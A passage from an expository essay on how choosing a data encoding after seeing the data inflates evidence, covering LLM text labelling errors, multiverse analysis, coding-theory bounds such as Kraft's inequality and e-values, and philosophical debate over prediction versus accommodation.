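The choice of encoding can also determine how predictable something appears to be. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) discusses using information about a social media post's author to predict how many times people will re-post it. A model can be almost 100 per cent accurate at predicting whether a post will get at least 10 re-posts. When the same model specification is used on the same data to predict the number of re-posts, R² is about 35 per cent, meaning that the predictions account for roughly a third of the variation in the counts.

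The accuracy is high because few posts reach 10 re-posts. If only one in a hundred did, a model that predicted "no" every time would be 99 per cent accurate but would never identify a popular post. The two results are consistent, but a researcher who has seen both could report either as the answer to whether popularity is predictable.

This difference arises because the cut-off has replaced a hard question with an easy one, not through luck, which played a part in the hospital's search for better weights. The model would probably be almost 100 per cent accurate on new posts too, so testing it on fresh data would not reveal the problem. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about the same work, Jessica Hullman adds that performance figures in machine learning are often close to the best case, while readers take them as what to expect.

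### Text labelled by language models

Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing statements about the economy than Labour ones. Someone has to label each sentence as left-wing or right-wing. Researchers used to pay assistants or experts to do this, but many now use a large language model. Those who do must choose a model, word the prompt and decide how to turn the output into a category. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how much these choices affect the conclusions.

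They collected 37 labelling tasks that already had human labels, ranging from humour detection to political ideology. They tested 18 models with 199 prompts, five to seven per task. This gave about 90 to 126 combinations of model and prompt for each task, which they call configurations. They also wrote 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one of two groups of texts, divided, for example, by party or by whether they contain a certain keyword.

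For each hypothesis, Baumann and colleagues ran the same regression on the human labels and on the labels from each configuration, and treated the human result as the truth. They counted a false positive if the model's labels gave a significant difference (p < 0.05) and the human labels did not. A false negative was the reverse. They counted a sign error if both differences were significant but in opposite directions.

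They then calculated how often a researcher searching through the configurations could find at least one that produced a particular error. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, some configuration produced one in 94.4 per cent of cases. Some configuration hid a real difference in 98.1 per cent of cases, and reversed one in 68.3 per cent. Even with only the seven best models, false positives were possible in 69.7 per cent of cases and false negatives in 68.1 per cent.

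The 94.4 per cent partly reflects the number of configurations, because ninety independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one false positive 99 per cent of the time. More worryingly, even when researchers do not search and a single configuration is chosen at random, the average false positive rate was between 26 and 33 per cent for every model, when it should have been about 5 per cent.

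The models' mistakes seem to be systematic rather than random, because assigning the labels at random gave a false positive rate of only 8 per cent. If a model tended to label anything written in a typically Conservative style as right-wing, for instance, its mistakes would fall mostly on one party's sentences and create a difference between the parties. Fixing the model and prompt in advance would prevent a search for the best-looking result but not remove this bias.

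Baumann and colleagues also computed an overall error rate, which gives equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. It ranged from 31 per cent for the best models to 50 per cent for the smallest. By task, it ranged from 5 per cent for humour detection to more than 65 per cent for some models on tasks such as classifying ideology. On one task, some configurations scored 93 per cent on F1, a standard measure of labelling accuracy, but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

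Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the study counts this as a false positive, although the evidence is almost the same. False positives were most common when the human p-value was just above 0.05, where the rate reached almost 70 per cent, but they remained common further from the threshold. The models, the best of which included GPT-4o, are also old by now, and current ones would probably make fewer errors. However, moving from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to one with 70 billion reduced the overall error rate only from 37 to 32 per cent.

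Human labels were the most effective remedy. Using 100 human-labelled texts and no model labels brought the false positive rate down to about 10 per cent. Adding uncorrected model labels for the remaining texts raised it to 30 per cent or more. Statistical corrections can use the human labels to estimate and remove the model's bias, and one reduced false positives to the intended 5 per cent. But these corrections missed many more real differences, in some cases raising the miss rate by 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall error rate was about 20 per cent, lower on average than with any method that used a model.

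This comparison favours human labels, because the study defines them as correct and excludes texts on which the annotators disagreed. Other remedies had less effect. Choosing whichever model did best on a human-labelled sample lowered the overall error rate by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o, and prompt style made very little difference. Baumann and colleagues also recommend choosing configurations before the analysis and reporting every one tested, which makes a deliberate search harder to hide.

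### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the reasonable options for each encoding choice, run every combination and report the full range of results. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) traces the method to work by Steegen and colleagues in 2016.

The hospital's analysts, for example, could include or exclude transfers, include or exclude dialysis patients, use any of five pairs of weights, and handle missing blood tests in three ways. That makes 2 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 60 encodings. If their hit rates ranged from 52 to 76 per cent, with a median of 61, readers would see that the reported 76 per cent was the highest of the 60 results.

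Simonsohn and colleagues developed a related method, the specification curve, in a 2020 paper. The curve arranges the estimates from lowest to highest and shows below each one which options produced it. If all the highest hit rates came from encodings that exclude transfers, readers would see this at once. Researchers can also test whether chance could explain the whole set of results by repeating every analysis on shuffled data, as Holländer and colleagues did with their search for a cut-off. If the real data produce more significant results than almost all of the shuffled data sets, chance is an unlikely explanation.

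The sixty results are not independent evidence, because they come from the same patients and tend to share the same errors. Standard methods for combining studies assume that each study adds new data. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) warns that these methods will probably understate the uncertainty when every result comes from one data set.

A more basic objection is that whoever decides which encodings are reasonable can tune that decision too. The 13 aggression scores from the shooting-game experiment form a small multiverse, with two significant results and a median p-value of 0.19. With no change in the participants' behaviour, adding several variants of the loud-blast count would probably make the effect look more robust, while adding variants of the first-round score would make it look weaker.

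*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives some idea of how much the list of alternative choices depends on who writes it. Several AI analysts looked for alternatives that would affect published findings. They identified 55 affected findings, but 41 of these were each identified by only one analyst. An expert then examined ten of the most consequential cases, five of which came from an AI agent that altered the original analyses. In two of those five, the change would have mattered, but the alternative was probably less defensible than the original choice. In the other three, it only slightly qualified the original paper's conclusion.

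*When AI Analysts Disagree* reports a different result. It covers ten papers, and every alternative analysis that overturned a conclusion had passed a separate validity check. The two studies examined different papers, so both could be right, but judgements of what is reasonable may also depend on who makes them. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own method, in which a single auditor rated the options for each paper. It is unclear how much the results would change with a different auditor.

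The objection is correct that a multiverse analysis still requires judgement, but the analysis makes that judgement easier to check. When an analyst publishes a list of sixty encodings instead of reporting only one, readers can more easily notice which are missing and, if the data are public, run those themselves. The list is more credible if the researchers write it before seeing the results, or if people with no stake in the outcome write it. Even then, it cannot prove that a result is robust, because an unlisted encoding might overturn it.

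Choosing one analysis in advance prevents tuning but does not make that analysis better than the alternatives. Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration (publicly recording the plan beforehand) to do little to reduce disagreement between analysts. A multiverse shows that disagreement but is of limited use when a measure has to trigger an action. If the sixty encodings disagree about whether the ward should flag a patient, the hospital still needs a rule for choosing between them.

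## What coding theory says about choosing a code after seeing the data

A multiverse analysis shows how far defensible encodings disagree, but not how much evidence an analyst loses by picking one after seeing the data. Coding theory provides a way to calculate that loss. In coding theory, an encoding is a rule for turning data into strings of bits, and the impressive result is a short description of the data rather than a high hit rate or a low p-value.

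### Prefix codes and Kraft's inequality

A code assigns a string of bits, called a codeword, to each possible message. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives an example in which the messages A, B, C and D have the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. The string 0111010110 then splits in only one way, into 0, 111, 0, 10 and 110, which is ADABC. This is a prefix code, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can recognise each codeword as soon as its last bit arrives. If the codewords were 10, 110, 1 and 0 instead, 110 could mean B, CA or CCD.

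Short codewords are scarce. Once 0 stands for A, no other codeword can begin with 0, so half of all possible strings are gone. A codeword of length l takes up a fraction 2^−l of them, and Kraft's inequality is the rule that these fractions cannot add up to more than 1:

Σ 2^−l ≤ 1.

The inequality can be proved by putting "0." in front of each codeword and reading the result as a binary fraction. The codeword 10 then covers every number whose binary expansion begins 0.10, which is the interval from 1/2 to 3/4. Two such intervals overlap only if one codeword begins with the other, which a prefix code rules out. The intervals therefore fit side by side between 0 and 1, so their total length is at most 1. In the example, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 is exactly 1, which leaves no room for a fifth message. Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, one can build a prefix code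 by assigning intervals from left to right, starting with the longest intervals.

Code lengths therefore correspond to probabilities. If data x have probability P(x), we can give them a codeword of −log₂ P(x) bits, rounded up. Likely data get short codewords, and the lengths satisfy Kraft's inequality because the probabilities sum to 1. Conversely, if a code uses L(x) bits for x, the numbers 2^−L(x) sum to at most 1 and can serve as probabilities. Bédard illustrates this with a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64 for each of the other four. A code with equal lengths needs 3 bits to report each winner, while the matching code needs 2 on average, and no prefix code has a lower average. Statisticians usually ignore the rounding, which adds less than one bit to the description of a whole data set.

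### The no-hypercompression inequality

Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair. Every sequence of 100 flips then has probability 2^−100, so the matching code uses 100 bits for each. Someone who suspects the coin favours heads might propose a code matched to a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. This code uses about 88 bits for a sequence with 70 heads, 12 fewer than the fair-coin code, but about 113 bits for a sequence with 50 heads.

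A fair coin will sometimes produce a sequence that the second code shortens, but we can bound how often this happens. Let P be the null hypothesis, let L₀(x) = −log₂ P(x) be its code length, and let L(x) be the code length under any other code fixed in advance.

1. Consider all the data sets on which L saves at least K bits, so that L(x) ≤ L₀(x) − K.
2. For each of them, P(x) = 2^−L₀(x) ≤ 2^−K × 2^−L(x).
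3. Add this up over all of them. The left side becomes the probability, under the null hypothesis, of saving at least K bits. The right side is 2^−K times a sum of terms 2^−L(x), and that sum is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality.
4. The probability of saving K or more bits is therefore at most 2^−K.

This is the no-hypercompression inequality. *A tutorial on MDL hypothesis testing for graph analysis* (Bloem and de Rooij, 2018) uses it as a significance test. A saving of 4.3 bits rejects the null hypothesis at the 5 per cent level. Under that hypothesis, a saving of 10 bits has a probability below one in a thousand, and one of 20 bits below one in a million. The proof does not require L to describe anything well, but a badly chosen code will rarely save any bits.

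Bloem and de Rooij warn that rejecting the null hypothesis does not confirm the pattern that inspired the code, since the saving may come from another feature of the code. They advise using the null hypothesis's code for everything except the pattern.

### A code built around the data

An analyst who chooses a code after seeing the data can always encode them in a single bit. Grünwald (2004) points out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that one can design a code that assigns the codeword 1 to the observed sequence and no codeword to any other. For 100 coin flips, this saves 99 bits. If the inequality applied, a saving that large would have a probability of at most 2^−99, but the analyst could have done the same with any sequence, so the saving was certain.

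The derivation fails at step 3. With a new code for each sequence, all 2^100 terms in the sum equal 1/2, so the sum is 2^99 instead of at most 1. The proof requires that the code not depend on the data, and fixing the code beforehand is the simplest way to ensure this.

In Grünwald's explanation, a sender and a receiver must agree on a code before the sender sees the data. If the sender instead chooses a code afterwards that encodes the 100-bit sequence as a single 1, the receiver cannot decode it. The sender would have to transmit the code as well, and any description of that code includes the sequence itself, so the full message is longer than the uncoded sequence.

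### Paying for the choice

Most tuning is milder than this, because the analyst picks from a limited list. Suppose the sender and receiver agree on 64 codes. The first covers only sequences that open with ten heads. It omits those ten flips and uses one bit for each of the other 90, which saves 10 bits. Each of the other 63 codes does the same for a different ten-flip opening.

Any one of these codes saves 10 bits with probability 1/1024. An analyst who looks at the flips and then picks the best code saves 10 bits whenever the opening matches any of the 64 patterns, which has probability 64/1024, or 1/16. But the message is readable only if the analyst also states which code was used, and naming one of 64 codes takes 6 bits. The net saving is therefore 4 bits with probability 1/16, which is exactly the highest probability the inequality allows for a saving of that size.

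Naming one of M codes takes log₂ M bits. Naming a code and then using it is itself a single prefix code that existed before the data, so the proof still applies. Analysts may tune freely within the list if they count the bits needed to name their choice. Naming one of 64 codes takes 6 bits, so to claim 10 bits of evidence they need a code that saves 16.

The 6-bit penalty for choosing among 64 codes is the Bonferroni correction expressed in bits, since dividing a significance threshold by 64 means requiring 6 more bits of evidence. Like the Bonferroni correction, the penalty is larger than necessary when the codes on the list are similar.

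The number of bits added to identify the chosen code depends on how many codes were on the list, not on how many the analyst tried. An analyst who notices that the flips open with ten heads and computes only the first code must still add 6 bits, because a different opening would have led to a different code. The same applies to Gelman and Loken's forking paths.

The codes' names can also differ in length. The analyst could give a favourite code a 1-bit name and the other 63 codes 7-bit names, which satisfies Kraft's inequality because 1/2 + 63/128 is less than 1. Grünwald describes a way to name the k-th item of an endless list in 2 log₂ k + 1 bits, so the first name takes 1 bit and the 64th takes 13. An analyst who ranks the codes by plausibility adds few bits if a plausible one works, but has to write the ranking before seeing the data.

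Bloem and de Rooij apply this to very large searches for cliques in networks, which are groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Their code names the members of a clique and then leaves out the links between them. Suppose there are 100 people, and under the null hypothesis any two are friends with probability one half. A clique of 10 saves 45 bits, one for each pair. But there are about 17 trillion groups of ten, so naming the right one takes 44 bits, and giving its size takes nearly 7 more. That is more than the clique saves, so it is no evidence against the null hypothesis. A clique of 20 saves 190 bits and takes about 76 to describe, for a net saving of about 114. Bloem and de Rooij conclude that one can check any number of cliques without a further correction, because the code length already includes the bits needed to name the chosen clique.

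### Two-part codes and the cost of precision

The Finnish information theorist Jorma Rissanen turned this accounting into a general method in 1978, according to Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*. The minimum description length principle, or MDL, recommends the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data with its help. A more elaborate hypothesis usually shortens the second part and lengthens the first.

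L(H) includes the bits needed to state the parameters. A code matched to a 70 per cent coin saves 11.87 bits on a sequence of 100 flips with 70 heads. If the analyst chose 70 per cent after counting the heads, the message has to include that number, which takes 6.66 bits because there are 101 possible fractions. That is more precision than the data support, since 100 flips can hardly distinguish a 70 per cent coin from a 69 per cent one. An analyst who allows only ten values (5, 15, 25 per cent and so on) needs 3.32 bits and loses little in fit.

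| How the analyst sets the bias | Saving | Charge | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent, fixed beforehand | 11.87 | 0 | 11.87 |
| Best of 101 fractions | 11.87 | 6.66 | 5.21 |
| Best of ten values (65 per cent) | 11.06 | 3.32 | 7.74 |
| Normalised maximum likelihood | 11.87 | 3.72 | 8.15 |

With n observations, roughly √n values of a parameter are worth distinguishing. Specifying one of them takes about ½ log₂ n bits, and specifying k parameters takes about (k/2) log₂ n. Similarly, specifying the hospital's lactate weight takes 6.6 bits if analysts choose it from the hundred values 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 10. It takes 3.3 bits if they choose from the whole numbers 1 to 10, which gives them fewer chances to find a weight that fits the data by luck.

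The code in the last row of the table, normalised maximum likelihood, doesn't name a parameter. It starts by giving each sequence the probability it would have under its own best-fitting bias. For 100 flips these numbers add up to about 13.2, so they are not probabilities, and no prefix code has the corresponding lengths. Dividing each number by 13.2 makes them sum to 1 and adds log₂ 13.2, or 3.72 bits, to the code length of every sequence. Grünwald gives a proof that no other code adds fewer bits in the worst case.

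All these bounds are valid but loose. Under a fair coin, the probability of a net saving of at least 8.15 bits is at most 0.0035, whereas an ordinary two-sided test of 70 heads in 100 flips gives a p-value of about 0.00008. The coding argument works for any code and any null hypothesis, but this generality makes the test less sensitive.

### E-values and continued data collection

Savings in bits can also be read as winnings in a bet. Let Q(x) = 2^−L(x) be the probability that corresponds to the alternative code's length L(x). If this code saves K bits, the ratio E = Q(x)/P(x) equals 2^K. Under the null hypothesis, the average of E is the sum of P(x) × Q(x)/P(x). This simplifies to the sum of Q(x), which is at most 1. Any non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis is an e-variable, and its value on the data is an e-value.

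*Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2020) describes an e-value as the payout on a ticket that costs $1. If the null hypothesis is true, buyers cannot expect to make a profit. A payout of $20 or more then has a probability of at most 1/20, because a higher probability would by itself push the average payout above $1. An e-value of 20 is therefore enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5 per cent level.

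E-values have an advantage over p-values when researchers look at their results and then decide whether to collect more data. With an ordinary test, that extra look raises the false positive rate, as Simmons and colleagues found. With e-values, the researcher bets the winnings from the first batch of data on the second, so the two payouts multiply and the savings in bits add up. Each new bet is fair or unfavourable given the results so far, so no stopping rule makes a series of such bets profitable on average. If the researcher can track the winnings in this way after every observation, Ville's inequality gives a stronger guarantee: the probability that the winnings ever reach c times the original stake is at most 1/c.

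This works only if the researcher sets each bet before seeing the outcome it pays on, although the bet can depend on earlier outcomes. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) show what goes wrong otherwise in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*. Suppose one gambler bets $1 on heads in a fair coin flip and another bets $1 on tails. One of them always ends up with $2, so an analyst who reports whichever gambler did better reports $2 every time. Splitting $1 between the two bets beforehand always returns exactly $1, which is fair.

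An analyst can likewise split a dollar equally among 64 codes. The total payout is at least 1/64 of what the best code would have paid on the whole dollar, so hedging adds at most 6 bits to the best code's length, the same number needed to name that code afterwards. It often adds fewer, because the other codes may pay something too.

Rejecting a null hypothesis requires a stronger result with an e-value than with a p-value. In an example from Grünwald and colleagues, an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level rejects the null hypothesis when the average of normally distributed observations is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. With 100 observations, a standard e-value requires about 3.3 standard errors, and a more efficient one about 2.7. Researchers can avoid collecting some of the extra data this requires by stopping early when the evidence is strong. In preliminary experiments with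 the t-test, Grünwald and colleagues found that stopping early reduced the data needed to about what the ordinary test requires.

### When normalised maximum likelihood fails

Normalised maximum likelihood gives a valid e-value if the analyst fixes the number of flips in advance. Polson and colleagues prove that the e-value does not in general stay valid if the analyst monitors the results continuously. This is because the divisor depends on the total number of flips: it is 2 for one flip, 2.5 for two and about 2.89 for three. If the first flip is tails, the method assigns a second tails a probability of 0.800 if two flips are planned, 0.795 if three are planned and 0.785 if seven are planned, so an analyst who has not decided when to stop has not settled how much to bet on the second flip.

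Suppose an analyst recalculates the e-value after every flip of a supposedly fair coin, and the first two flips are a head and a tail. The e-value is then 0.40, and it will rise to 0.41 after the third flip whether the coin lands heads or tails. A fair bet cannot guarantee a gain, so these e-values do not track the winnings from a fair bet.

Polson and colleagues recommend prequential codes, which predict each observation only from those before it. After m coin flips with h heads, for example, the analyst can set the probability of heads on the next flip to (h + ½)/(m + 1). The bets are then fair whenever the analyst stops. For a coin, normalised maximum likelihood never gives a sequence more than about 1.4 times its prequential probability, so continuous monitoring with it could raise a 5 per cent error bound to 7 per cent at most. The increase could be larger with other models. Since the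 prequential code for a coin is at most about half a bit longer, there is little reason to risk using normalised maximum likelihood when monitoring.

### The first code is arbitrary too

Nothing so far limits which codes a researcher puts on the original list. A researcher who hopes to find too many heads can give short codewords to sequences full of heads. It may seem that the tuning still happens, only earlier, when the list is written.

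This objection fails for false positives, because the no-hypercompression inequality holds for any code that does not depend on the data. A poor choice of code only makes real effects harder to detect. The objection is stronger against the claim that one hypothesis is simpler than another. Grünwald accepts that a hypothesis can have a long description in one code and a short one in another, but answers that normalised maximum likelihood specifies one code for each model. However, the divisor in its formula is infinite for many common models, including a normal distribution with an unknown mean. Grünwald and Roos deal with this by adding a weighting function, which the analyst has to choose.

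A more ambitious answer uses Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it on a universal computer, which can run any program given a suitable interpreter. This length depends on the computer, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that every string's complexities on the two machines differ by at most c. A program for V can run on U with an interpreter for V in front of it, so a string's complexity on U exceeds its complexity on V by at most the length of that interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, so c can be the length of the longer interpreter.

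Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, accordingly call the shortest description length "asymptotically unique and objective". The word "asymptotically" is important because the constant does not grow with the data, so it hardly matters for a very long string but can matter a great deal for a short one. Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the theory's inventors, doubted that anyone could remove the constant without being arbitrary. He expected description lengths on reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, in a 1965 passage quoted in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004). That is precise enough for the text of *War and Peace*, Kolmogorov's example, but useless for 100 coin flips, which take only 100 bits to write out in full.

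Complexity values can differ by much more between unreasonable machines. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) notes that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to exploit this by altering an ordinary universal machine so that one very short program prints a chosen string. The altered machine is still universal, so every string has minimal complexity on some machine, as *LT^2C^2* (2013) also observes. This is the same trick as the one-bit code, with the data hidden in the machine's design.

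The remedy is again to choose the machine before flipping the coin. Fewer than 2^90 programs are shorter than 90 bits, so on any machine fewer than one in 1,024 of the 2^100 sequences can be shortened by more than 10 bits. Two laboratories with different machines may disagree about which sequences those are, and neither can prove the other wrong from 100 flips. But if both chose their machines beforehand, each will mistake a fair coin for a biased one at no more than its stated error rate.

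## Whether it matters when an encoding was chosen

The coding bound protects only an analyst who chooses a code, or a list of codes, before seeing the data. Several philosophers and statisticians deny that evidence can depend on timing, because they think the same data should support the same conclusion whatever the researcher did beforehand.

Suppose two researchers analyse Holländer and colleagues' breast cancer data, and both report that patients with an S-phase fraction above 10.7 per cent fared worse, with a p-value of 0.007. One wrote down the cut-off before opening the file, and the other found it by searching the data. Although their patients, cut-off and results are the same, only the second researcher's p-value needs correcting, to 0.123, because the cut-off came from a search.

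### The case that timing is irrelevant

The argument that both papers contain equally good evidence has three premises:

1. How strongly data support a hypothesis depends only on the data and the hypothesis, and in particular on how probable the hypothesis makes the data compared with its rivals.
2. The planner and the searcher have the same data and the same hypothesis.
3. What a researcher did or intended is part of neither. The tumours grew as they did whenever somebody chose 10.7.

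The first premise is close to the likelihood principle. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed data. Under the principle, two results carry the same evidence about an unknown quantity if their likelihoods are proportional for every value of that quantity. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times and tails three times. One researcher had planned to stop after 12 flips, another after the third tail. If p is the probability of heads, the likelihood is proportional to p⁹(1 − p)³ under both plans, so the evidence about p is the same. But the one-sided p-value for a fair coin is 0.073 under the first plan and 0.033 under the second, because p-values include the probabilities of more extreme results that did not occur, and those results differ between the plans.

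*“Additivity” versus “Maxitivity”* (2010) recounts the statistician John Pratt's argument for ignoring results that never occurred. He reasoned that if an accurate voltmeter reads 87, it does not matter whether its scale stopped at 100 or at 1,000.

In 1962 Allan Birnbaum argued that the likelihood principle follows from two principles that most statisticians accept, sufficiency and conditionality. Sufficiency lets an analyst replace the data with any summary that keeps all the information about the unknown quantity. Under conditionality, if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, only the one actually run matters. The philosopher Deborah Mayo disputes the derivation in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2013). A reply, *Discussion of “On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle”* (2014), argues that she confuses Birnbaum's conditionality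 principle with a different one. The dispute matters less to Bayesians, because they derive a form of the likelihood principle directly from the rules of conditional probability, as a second *Discussion* of Mayo's paper (2014) points out.

John Maynard Keynes defended the third premise in 1921. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some reason to believe it, and that this reason adds support. If the hypothesis was only a guess, proposing it first adds nothing. On this view, the planner has a stronger case only if there was a reason to choose 10.7, and that reason would support the searcher's case equally well.

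Some philosophers have replied that a hypothesis built to fit the data never risked failing, so the fit cannot support it. Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. If 300 of 1,000 draws are black, we can use them to construct the hypothesis that about 30 per cent of the tickets are black, and the same draws support it very well. Alan Musgrave noted that if the route to a theory mattered, the same evidence could support the same theory to different degrees depending on which scientist proposed it. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, agrees that this would be absurd.

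### Timing as a sign of overfitting

Musgrave's point applies to cut-offs too. A cut-off of 10.7 per cent will perform equally well on new patients no matter who chose it, so someone who reads both papers should have a single expectation of how it will do. When the cut-off was chosen can affect that expectation only by giving the reader new information.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that knowing when a researcher chose a theory can help a reader judge whether she overfitted the data. In their example, Penny Predictor forms a theory from part of the data and then accurately predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator has all the data before she proposes hers. How they arrived at their theories makes no further difference if the theories are the same or if a reader can check both for overfitting. But a reader who knows neither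 the theories nor the methods can take Penny's accurate predictions, though not Annie's close fit, as a sign that the researcher did not overfit.

They check a theory for overfitting with the Akaike criterion, which scores a model by the logarithm of its best likelihood minus k, the number of adjustable parameters. A cut-off adds one to k if it was searched for and nothing if it was fixed, so the planner's model scores better even though both researchers end up with the same rule. The scores differ because the criterion estimates how well a way of fitting models predicts on average, not how well one particular rule will do. The penalty is probably too small here, because its derivation assumes that the fit changes smoothly as a parameter moves, whereas the fit of a cut-off jumps each time it passes a patient's value.

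Timing can also be a sign of knowledge. *The Problem of New Evidence* (Hitzig and Stegenga, 2020) compares two cases. Getting 503 heads in 1,000 flips is equally good evidence that a coin is fair whether someone proposed that hypothesis before or after the flips. But if Joe says a lottery is rigged in Mary's favour, it matters a great deal whether he says so before or after she wins, because if he says it before, he may well know something about how the lottery works. Keynes could accept this, since Joe's inside knowledge is a reason to believe him apart from the win.

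### Worrall on fitted parameters

Worrall also denies that the order of theory and evidence matters in itself, but he thinks that data used to set a parameter support less than they seem to. For example, the wave theory of light does not fix the wavelength of sodium light. Physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark bands that the light produces after passing through two slits. The bands then support a particular wavelength, given that light is a wave, but they do not support the claim that light is a wave. Worrall says the same of a creationist theory adjusted to include the fossils. Given creationism, the fossils support the adjusted version, but they add no support for creationism itself.

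In the S-phase example, the general claim is that patients above some threshold fare worse. The searcher used the data to set the threshold, so the data support 10.7 per cent if a threshold exists. They are weaker evidence that one exists, because the searcher would have chosen another number if the data had been different.

A significant cut-off found by searching is still some evidence that the marker is useful, because a search through a useless marker finds one only about 40 per cent of the time. Worrall's distinction does not allow for this intermediate degree of support, because he largely confines his account to theories that strictly entail the evidence.

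### Severity

Mayo rejects the first premise. In her account, a hypothesis passes a severe test when it probably would not have passed, or passed so well, if it were false. This depends on what the procedure would have done with other data, which the likelihood principle treats as irrelevant. A useless marker would fail the planner's 5 per cent test 95 per cent of the time, so the planner's minimum severity is 0.95. The search passed the marker in 44 of Holländer and colleagues' 100 shuffled data sets, so the searcher's minimum severity is about 0.56.

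Mayo accepts some hypotheses built from the data. A teacher who averages a list of exam scores bases her claim about the class average on that list, but the claim could hardly fit the scores if it were false, so it passes a severe test. Mayo contrasts this with a study that looked for correlations between infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, and later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many pairs to compare, some correlations were likely to appear by chance, and a researcher who picks those out afterwards has not tested them severely.

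Hitchcock and Sober object that Mayo defines severity in two different ways in these cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she accepts that there are two versions but says they express a single idea.

### How a Bayesian can take account of a search

Critics often say that Bayesians cannot object to a search, because they accept the first premise. In *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025), Mayo complains that Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, do not guard against selective searching.

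Hitzig and Stegenga try to show that Bayesians can object to searching the data for a hypothesis. In their example, a drug trial finds no effect overall, or among men, women, the young or the old, but the researcher then combines age with sex and finds an effect among young men. Evidence E supports a hypothesis H to the extent that P(E|H) exceeds P(E), and they argue that the search raises P(E). Some subgroup was likely to show an effect, just as lightning is very likely to strike someone twice, even though it is very unlikely to strike a particular woman twice. The search can also raise P(E|H), because the researcher shapes the hypothesis to fit the evidence. They conclude that searching sometimes weakens the support for a hypothesis and sometimes strengthens it.

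To make P(E) high, they have to describe the evidence as "some subgroup showed an effect", which discards the fact that the subgroup was young men. Their defense of leaving out details covers only those irrelevant to the hypothesis, and this one is relevant because the hypothesis is about young men. A Bayesian can keep the detail and still account for the search.

Suppose the hospital has twenty unrelated blood markers. There is a 20 per cent chance that exactly one of them predicts death and an 80 per cent chance that none does. The test detects a useful marker 80 per cent of the time and wrongly passes a useless one 5 per cent of the time. A searcher with no idea which marker is best tests all twenty, and only marker X gives a significant result. There are three possible explanations:

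| Explanation | Probability of the explanation and this result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| X is useful | 0.01 × 0.80 × 0.95¹⁹ | 16% |
| No marker is useful | 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ | 80% |
| Another marker is useful, but the test missed it | 0.19 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁸ | 4% |

The chance that X is useful has risen from 1 to 16 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the markers is useful is still 20 per cent. The search therefore provided no evidence about whether any of them is useful.

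Now suppose a planner has a physiological reason to give X alone a 20 per cent chance of being useful, tests only X, and gets a significant result. The chance that X is useful is now 0.16/(0.16 + 0.04), or 80 per cent.

Mayo is right that the Bayes factor does not reveal the problem here. The Bayes factor for the hypothesis that X is useful, against the hypothesis that no marker is, equals 0.80/0.05, or 16, for both researchers. The difference between them comes from the prior probability, which was 20 per cent for the planner's marker and 1 per cent for each of the searcher's. Hitzig and Stegenga assume the same prior in both of their scenarios, so they have to look for the difference elsewhere. The calculation agrees with Keynes, since the planner's advantage comes entirely from having had a reason to choose X.

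### Rubin on departures from a plan

In *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, Rubin (2025) argues that departing from a plan need not make a test less severe in Karl Popper's sense. Popper measured severity as p(e | h, b)/p(e | b), where h is the hypothesis, e the evidence and b the background knowledge that scientists accept for the purposes of the test. The formula does not include how the researcher arrived at e or h, so someone who ran many tests, kept the one that worked and invented a hypothesis to match it could still report a severe test. Popper also required sincere attempts at refutation. Rubin thinks other scientists can judge sincerity from public information, by asking whether the evidence was improbable beforehand and whether a serious rival theory predicted something else.

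An error statistician can reply that this judgement depends on what b includes. If critics know that the hospital tested twenty useless markers, they will not be surprised that at least one passed, since the chance of that was 64 per cent. Rubin would answer that the claim concerns only marker X, whose false positive rate is 5 per cent. This is true of X, but the hospital would have written the same paper about any other marker that passed. Critics can allow for this only if they know about the search.

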